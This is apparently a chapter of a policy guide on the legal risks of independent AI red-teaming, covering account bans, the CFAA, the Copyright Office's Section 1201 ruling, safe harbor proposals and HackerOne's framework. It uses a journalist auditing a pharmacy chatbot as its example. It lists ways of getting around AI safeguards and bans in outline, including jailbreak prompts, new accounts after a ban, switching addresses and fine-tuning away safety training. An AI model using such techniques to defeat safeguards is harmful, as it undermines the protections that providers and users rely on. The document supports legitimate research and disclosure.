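| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Using a computer without authorization | The company or prosecutors | Whether breaking the terms makes access unauthorized |
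| Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act | Getting around a technical lock on copyrighted software | The company or, in some cases, prosecutors | Which AI safeguards count as locks |
| Laws on illegal content | Making or keeping images of child sexual abuse | Prosecutors | Whether testers have any exemption |

"The company" may be the pharmacy chain, the AI company whose model it rents, or both.

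### Bans and broken contracts

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended accounts during public-interest research. The paper omits most of the details to protect the researchers, but it describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author, who was testing whether the image generator Midjourney copies protected work.

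Midjourney banned Southen twice and changed its terms to threaten legal action against people who use the service to try to infringe copyright. He opened two more accounts and finished the project, but lost those accounts too, along with the subscription fees. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) describes this case and another that ended differently. Researchers who tested ways around chatbots' safeguards left Baidu's Ernie out of their main experiment, partly because repeated attempts led to account suspensions.

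Bans can affect how much outsiders know about each product. Longpre and colleagues observed that most independent testing covered Meta's Llama models, which researchers can run on their own computers, and OpenAI's models, partly because OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. A company that bans testers quickly may have fewer published failures than a more tolerant competitor with a safer product.

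In early 2024, companies' policies prohibited activities such as "adversarial testing", bypassing safety guardrails and generating hate speech. Of the seven companies that Longpre and colleagues reviewed, only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when enforcing their policies, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney appeared to have an appeals process. Terms can also limit ordinary measurement. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers restrict benchmarking.

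Even large companies can lose access. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken terms that forbid customers from using Claude to build competing products. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Anthropic was thus deciding which uses of its own model counted as evaluation, and a journalist would have far less bargaining power than OpenAI.

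People usually have to accept the terms of service to open an account, so a tester who breaks them may be breaking a contract. In 2023, the social network X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, partly for breach of contract, over how the group collected data for its reports. A federal judge dismissed the case in March 2024, finding that X wanted to punish the group for its speech, and X appealed. Defending against even an unsuccessful lawsuit takes time and money. Longpre and colleagues cite a 2023 news report that more than 100 researchers had stopped studying X because they feared a lawsuit.

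### When testing might count as hacking

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) allows lawsuits and criminal charges against people who access a computer without authorization or exceed their authorized access. The journalist would have working passwords for the invented customers' accounts, but the chain never agreed to give accounts to fictitious people.

Two rulings make it harder to bring a case against the journalist. Christian Sandvig, who co-wrote the 2014 paper on audit designs, helped bring *Sandvig v. Barr*, in which researchers wanted to create false profiles on job sites to look for discrimination. A federal court held in 2020 that breaking a website's terms is not in itself a crime under the CFAA. A year later, in *Van Buren v. United States*, the Supreme Court ruled that people don't exceed their access just by using it for a forbidden purpose. But it left open whether only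 technical barriers can limit what someone may access, or whether contracts and policies can too.

Opening a new account after a ban is probably riskier than opening the first one under a false name, because the company has now told the tester to stay out. Companies may also describe ordinary prompting as hacking. OpenAI did so in 2024, when it asked a court to dismiss claims in a New York Times copyright lawsuit and said the newspaper had hacked ChatGPT to get its evidence.

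Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, though companies can still sue. The policy defines such research as looking for a "security flaw or vulnerability", and a chatbot that gives out the wrong drug dose has neither in the usual sense. CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* quotes Ilona Cohen, chief legal and policy officer at HackerOne, a company that runs programs for reporting software flaws, as saying that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". The article also reports that HackerOne had pressed the department for guidance on AI.

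### The Copyright Office's decision on AI testing

Section 1201 forbids people to get around technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, which include software. Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant exemptions on the advice of the Register of Copyrights. Security researchers already have one. In the 2024 round, Jonathan Weiss petitioned for another to cover research on bias in generative AI. Supporters, including several researchers behind the safe harbor paper, wanted it to cover other harmful outputs too.

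The Register recommended refusing. She called the research socially important and thought it was probably fair use, but she found that Section 1201 wasn't what stood in its way. A measure controls access, in the law's sense, only if people need to supply information or go through some process to get in, as they do with a password. She applied that test to the techniques that researchers had described:

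| Technique | The Register's reading | Limits of the reading |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a new account after a ban, or using a colleague's | Most district courts don't treat the use of valid login details as circumvention | Breaking into a login system could violate Section 1201 |
| Getting past limits on the number of requests | Waiting longer between requests obeys the limit, and switching network addresses probably isn't circumvention | There was little evidence about switching addresses |
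| Jailbreak prompts, worded to get around safeguards | The system appears to process them like any other prompt | Seemingly random strings of text come closest to circumvention |
| Further training that weakens the safeguards | Safety training is unlikely to count as a lock | The researchers had discussed this only briefly |

Filters and safety training don't lock people out of a chatbot, she reasoned, because an almost endless variety of prompts gets through. The obstacles researchers described came from the companies' terms and control of accounts. None of the evidence showed that Section 1201 itself had stopped a study. Midjourney, for instance, had banned Southen without threatening him under that law.

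The decision gives the journalist a good argument if the chain makes a claim under Section 1201. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, whose Hacking Policy Council had supported the exemption, welcomed the decision for that reason. But the center slightly overstates the decision when it says the office "clarified" that these techniques alone do not violate the law. The Register based her reading on a limited record and used words like "appear" and "unlikely", and a court could disagree with her. She also wrote, "This is not an approval of this conduct," about opening new accounts to break a platform's terms.

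She also considered only systems that people use over the internet. Suppose the pharmacy has a phone app that stores the chatbot's system prompt in an encrypted file. Breaking the encryption to read it would be quite different from sending clever prompts. The center warns that Section 1201 probably still forbids breaking encryption for AI research that isn't about security.

An exemption wouldn't have removed the other risks. At a hearing, a lawyer for entertainment companies that opposed the exemption said the office "can't immunize researchers from terms of service violations and contract liability". Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, who supported the exemption, made a similar point about the CFAA in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024).

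Petitions for new exemptions in the next round closed on August 24, 2026, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). The office has sorted the requests for new or wider exemptions into ten classes. Supporters have until December 7, 2026, to submit evidence, and opponents have until February 22, 2027. Supporters can then reply until March 22. Renewed exemptions will run from October 2027 to October 2030.

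*The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026) reports that the office intends to renew the security-research exemption. It also lists exemption classes that include captioning, disc playback, smart TVs, video games and repair. The office confirmed that an existing exemption lets academic researchers at nonprofit institutions break digital locks to compile training data for AI models, but that exemption doesn't protect people who test commercial chatbots.

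### Content that is illegal to make

Longpre and colleagues warn that knowingly asking a model for certain content can be a crime in some places, even if the purpose is to test the safeguards. Tests of image generators may raise this problem, though the pharmacy test doesn't. A company that promises not to sue still can't give testers permission to break criminal law. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments issue clear guidelines for such testing and, where appropriate, create legal protections.

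The UK government proposed such a protection in a November 2025 amendment to its Crime and Policing Bill. Making indecent images of children is a crime there, so developers risked prosecution if they checked whether a model could produce them. The amendment would let the government authorize AI developers and child-safety organizations to run these tests. A journalist who ran them without authorization would still be breaking the law.

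The risk also affects people who only collect images. A researcher who downloads a random sample of 20,000 public images from a chatbot, as two groups did with Grok, may receive illegal ones without asking for any. Before starting, researchers should get legal advice on what to do with such images and whom they must notify.

### Two promises from the company

Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies voluntarily make two promises. The first is a legal safe harbor, under which a company would promise not to sue anyone, including under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, for good-faith research that follows its disclosure rules. It would treat the research as authorized under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and waive any terms that forbid it. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the research was in good faith.

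The second promise is a technical safe harbor. The company would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize the accounts of good-faith researchers, even if their findings might hurt its interests. It would offer an independent review of research proposals and an appeals process for suspended accounts, and it would restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. Southen's case shows why the legal promise alone isn't enough, since Midjourney stopped him several times without going to court.

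In return, researchers would have to:

- test only the systems that the company's rules cover
- report any flaw promptly
- keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publishing them would be illegal
- avoid violating privacy, disrupting the service or harming other users
- stop testing if they come across other people's data, report it at once and delete their copies

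Some companies already had safe harbors in 2024, but most covered only traditional security problems, such as breaking into accounts. Meta and Anthropic reserved "final and sole discretion for whether you are acting in good faith", which the proposal would not allow. OpenAI extended its protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper, but the researchers still found the scope ambiguous.

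A company could run the technical safe harbor in two ways. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse of the access they grant, a role similar to one the University of Michigan has played for research on Meta's social media data. This could shut people out if companies accept only a few partner organizations. Alternatively, the company could let people test without approval and give them a fair appeal if it suspends them.

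More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting safe harbors for outside AI research in March 2024. Almost a year later, Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reported that none of the seven companies offered comprehensive protection. Klyman and colleagues explain that companies' lawyers tend to avoid risk, and that several companies said they wouldn't change their policies until a government forced them to. Klyman's team wanted the US Congress to extend a proposed safe harbor for social media research to generative AI platforms.

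The paper's evidence that fear deters researchers comes mostly from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. The authors acknowledge that this sample leaves out people who gave up on such research or never started. The Copyright Office looked in the paper for specific studies that Section 1201 had deterred and found none. The evidence of suspensions is better than that of abandoned projects, which are hard to count because they produce no publication.

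### Reporting a flaw to everyone it affects

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 follow-up, covers what happens after a tester finds a flaw. It argues that many researchers never report the flaws they find, or tell only one developer although other companies' systems may have the same flaw, according to a summary by Nadine Farid Johnson. She is policy director at the Knight Institute, which campaigns for a safe harbor for research on online platforms. The paper's 34 authors call for legal protection, guidance on testing and a central system for passing on reports. They also want governments to favor systems that outsiders have tested when buying AI.

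The pharmacy chatbot shows why a central system would help. If the bad advice comes from the rented model, other chains that use the model may have the same problem, and the journalist has no list of them. A report to the AI company could reach them all only if the company passes it on. If the advice comes from the chain's own system prompt, the AI company may be unable to fix it. The journalist can't tell where the advice comes from, so both companies should get the report.

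The 90-day period suits a flaw that criminals could exploit before the company fixes it. It is harder to justify when ordinary questions put customers at risk, because they would keep getting bad advice for three months. A product can also change in that time, as ChatGPT did when OpenAI introduced and withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o within a week. The journalist could give the chain a few days to respond, then publish the failure rate and the dates while withholding any wording that reliably defeats the safeguards. A safe harbor that requires a fixed 90-day silence wouldn't protect a journalist who did this.

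### HackerOne's framework

HackerOne (2026) turned part of the idea into a standard promise that its customers can adopt, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, announced on January 20. Organizations that adopt it agree to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, not to take legal action and to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). They also agree to support researchers if someone else makes a claim over authorized research.

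The framework covers only AI systems that the adopting organization owns or controls, so the journalist would need promises from both the pharmacy chain and the AI company that supplies its model. If only the chain adopted it, the chain couldn't sue the journalist for a good-faith test of its chatbot, but the AI company might still object. If only the AI company adopted it, the chain could still ban the invented customers.

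Good faith can also be hard to define for AI research. In guidance on its older safe harbor for security research, HackerOne gives extortion as an example of bad faith and tells both sides in a dispute to look to the field's common best practices. Those practices offer little help with questions specific to AI audits, such as whether 20 invented customers are acceptable or how many harmful prompts are too many. A tester who relies on the framework should get an answer in writing first.

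Organizations that adopt the framework can show a banner on their HackerOne profile, so testers can check for it before they start. The large AI companies have mostly kept control of their own programs. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI chooses members of its testing network through applications and commissions the work itself, sometimes for as little as five to ten hours a year. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic responded to CyberScoop's questions about the framework.

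Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop describes it, lets security researchers do only what is "minimally required" to show that a vulnerability exists. That limit is sensible for someone who has found a way into a database. If it were applied to a chatbot's answers, testers could show that the chatbot sometimes gives unsafe answers but could not measure how often, because they would have to stop at the first one.

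### Misuse under cover of research

Companies have good reasons to restrict some of this activity. Someone who uses a script to send thousands of harmful prompts may be a criminal looking for a weakness, and the company can't tell the sender's intent from the prompts. Anthropic says it asks researchers to coordinate the timing of publication to prevent harm to its services, customers and others. Reviewing applications also takes staff, and Longpre and colleagues suspect that some researchers never get an answer because of backlogs.

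Their main reply is that a safe harbor protects people based on what they did. Someone who claims to be a researcher but sells a working attack has broken the disclosure rules and gets no protection. Research that was already illegal stays illegal. This reply is strong when it comes to lawsuits, because a court can examine the tester's conduct afterwards.

Banning an account after review can't take back instructions for making a weapon that the user has already received. Klyman and colleagues say that safety testing "does not entail additional safety risks" because foreign adversaries will find the flaws anyway. That claim is too strong, since a published attack can also reach people who would never have found it on their own. The safe harbor proposal includes a confidentiality period partly for this reason.

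The two ways of running a technical safe harbor therefore suit different tests, and a single rule would be too loose for weapons research or too strict for questions about medicines. Approval in advance is worth the delay for research on weapons or malware. An impostor could misuse almost nothing in an answer about paracetamol, so the chain could let people test freely and restore any suspended accounts on appeal.

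### What protection adds to a test

Bans can bias a test's results as well as shrink its sample. Suppose the journalist writes 100 ordinary questions, which the chatbot gets wrong 1% of the time, and 100 in which the customer pushes for an early dose, which it gets wrong 20% of the time. The full test should find about 21 failures in 200 answers, or 10.5%. If the chain bans the accounts after the journalist has asked all the ordinary questions but only 20 of the others, the test should find about 5 failures in 120 answers, or 4.2%. The measured failure rate falls by more than half because the ban prevented most of the questions that were likeliest to produce failures.

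A null result is also weaker if the test is cut short. After 3,000 different questions without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.1% on the failure rate. If a ban ends the test after 300, the bound is 1%. A tester who loses the accounts in March may be unable to repeat the test in June to see whether the chain has fixed anything, and a tester who can't use invented customers can't safely compare how two different histories affect the advice. A safe harbor that covers automation and false names would help with all of these problems and make it safer to publish the prompts so others could check the result.

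But protection can also help a provider recognize testers and treat them differently. Longpre and colleagues suggest tracing approved testing through each partner organization's API keys, which would make those requests easy to pick out. An appeals process avoids this, because testers don't have to identify themselves unless the provider suspends them. Testers who register should also use some ordinary customers' accounts.

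Even with complete protection from bans and lawsuits, the journalist wouldn't know the system prompt, which version of the model answered or how many customers asked the same thing. Finding out would still require the company's records or a legal right to data. A safe harbor mainly helps testers estimate failure rates and make comparisons, which depend on sample size and repetition.

The journalist should start with a small test, with messages typed by hand from a few real people's accounts, and run it without asking for permission, because asking would alert the chain. Before starting, the journalist should save dated copies of the chain's terms and the AI company's usage policy, and ask a lawyer about the script and the invented customers. If the small test turns up unsafe advice, the journalist can report it to both companies and ask for written permission to run the larger test. If either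 refuses, the journalist can state this in the article, along with the small test's wider margin of error.
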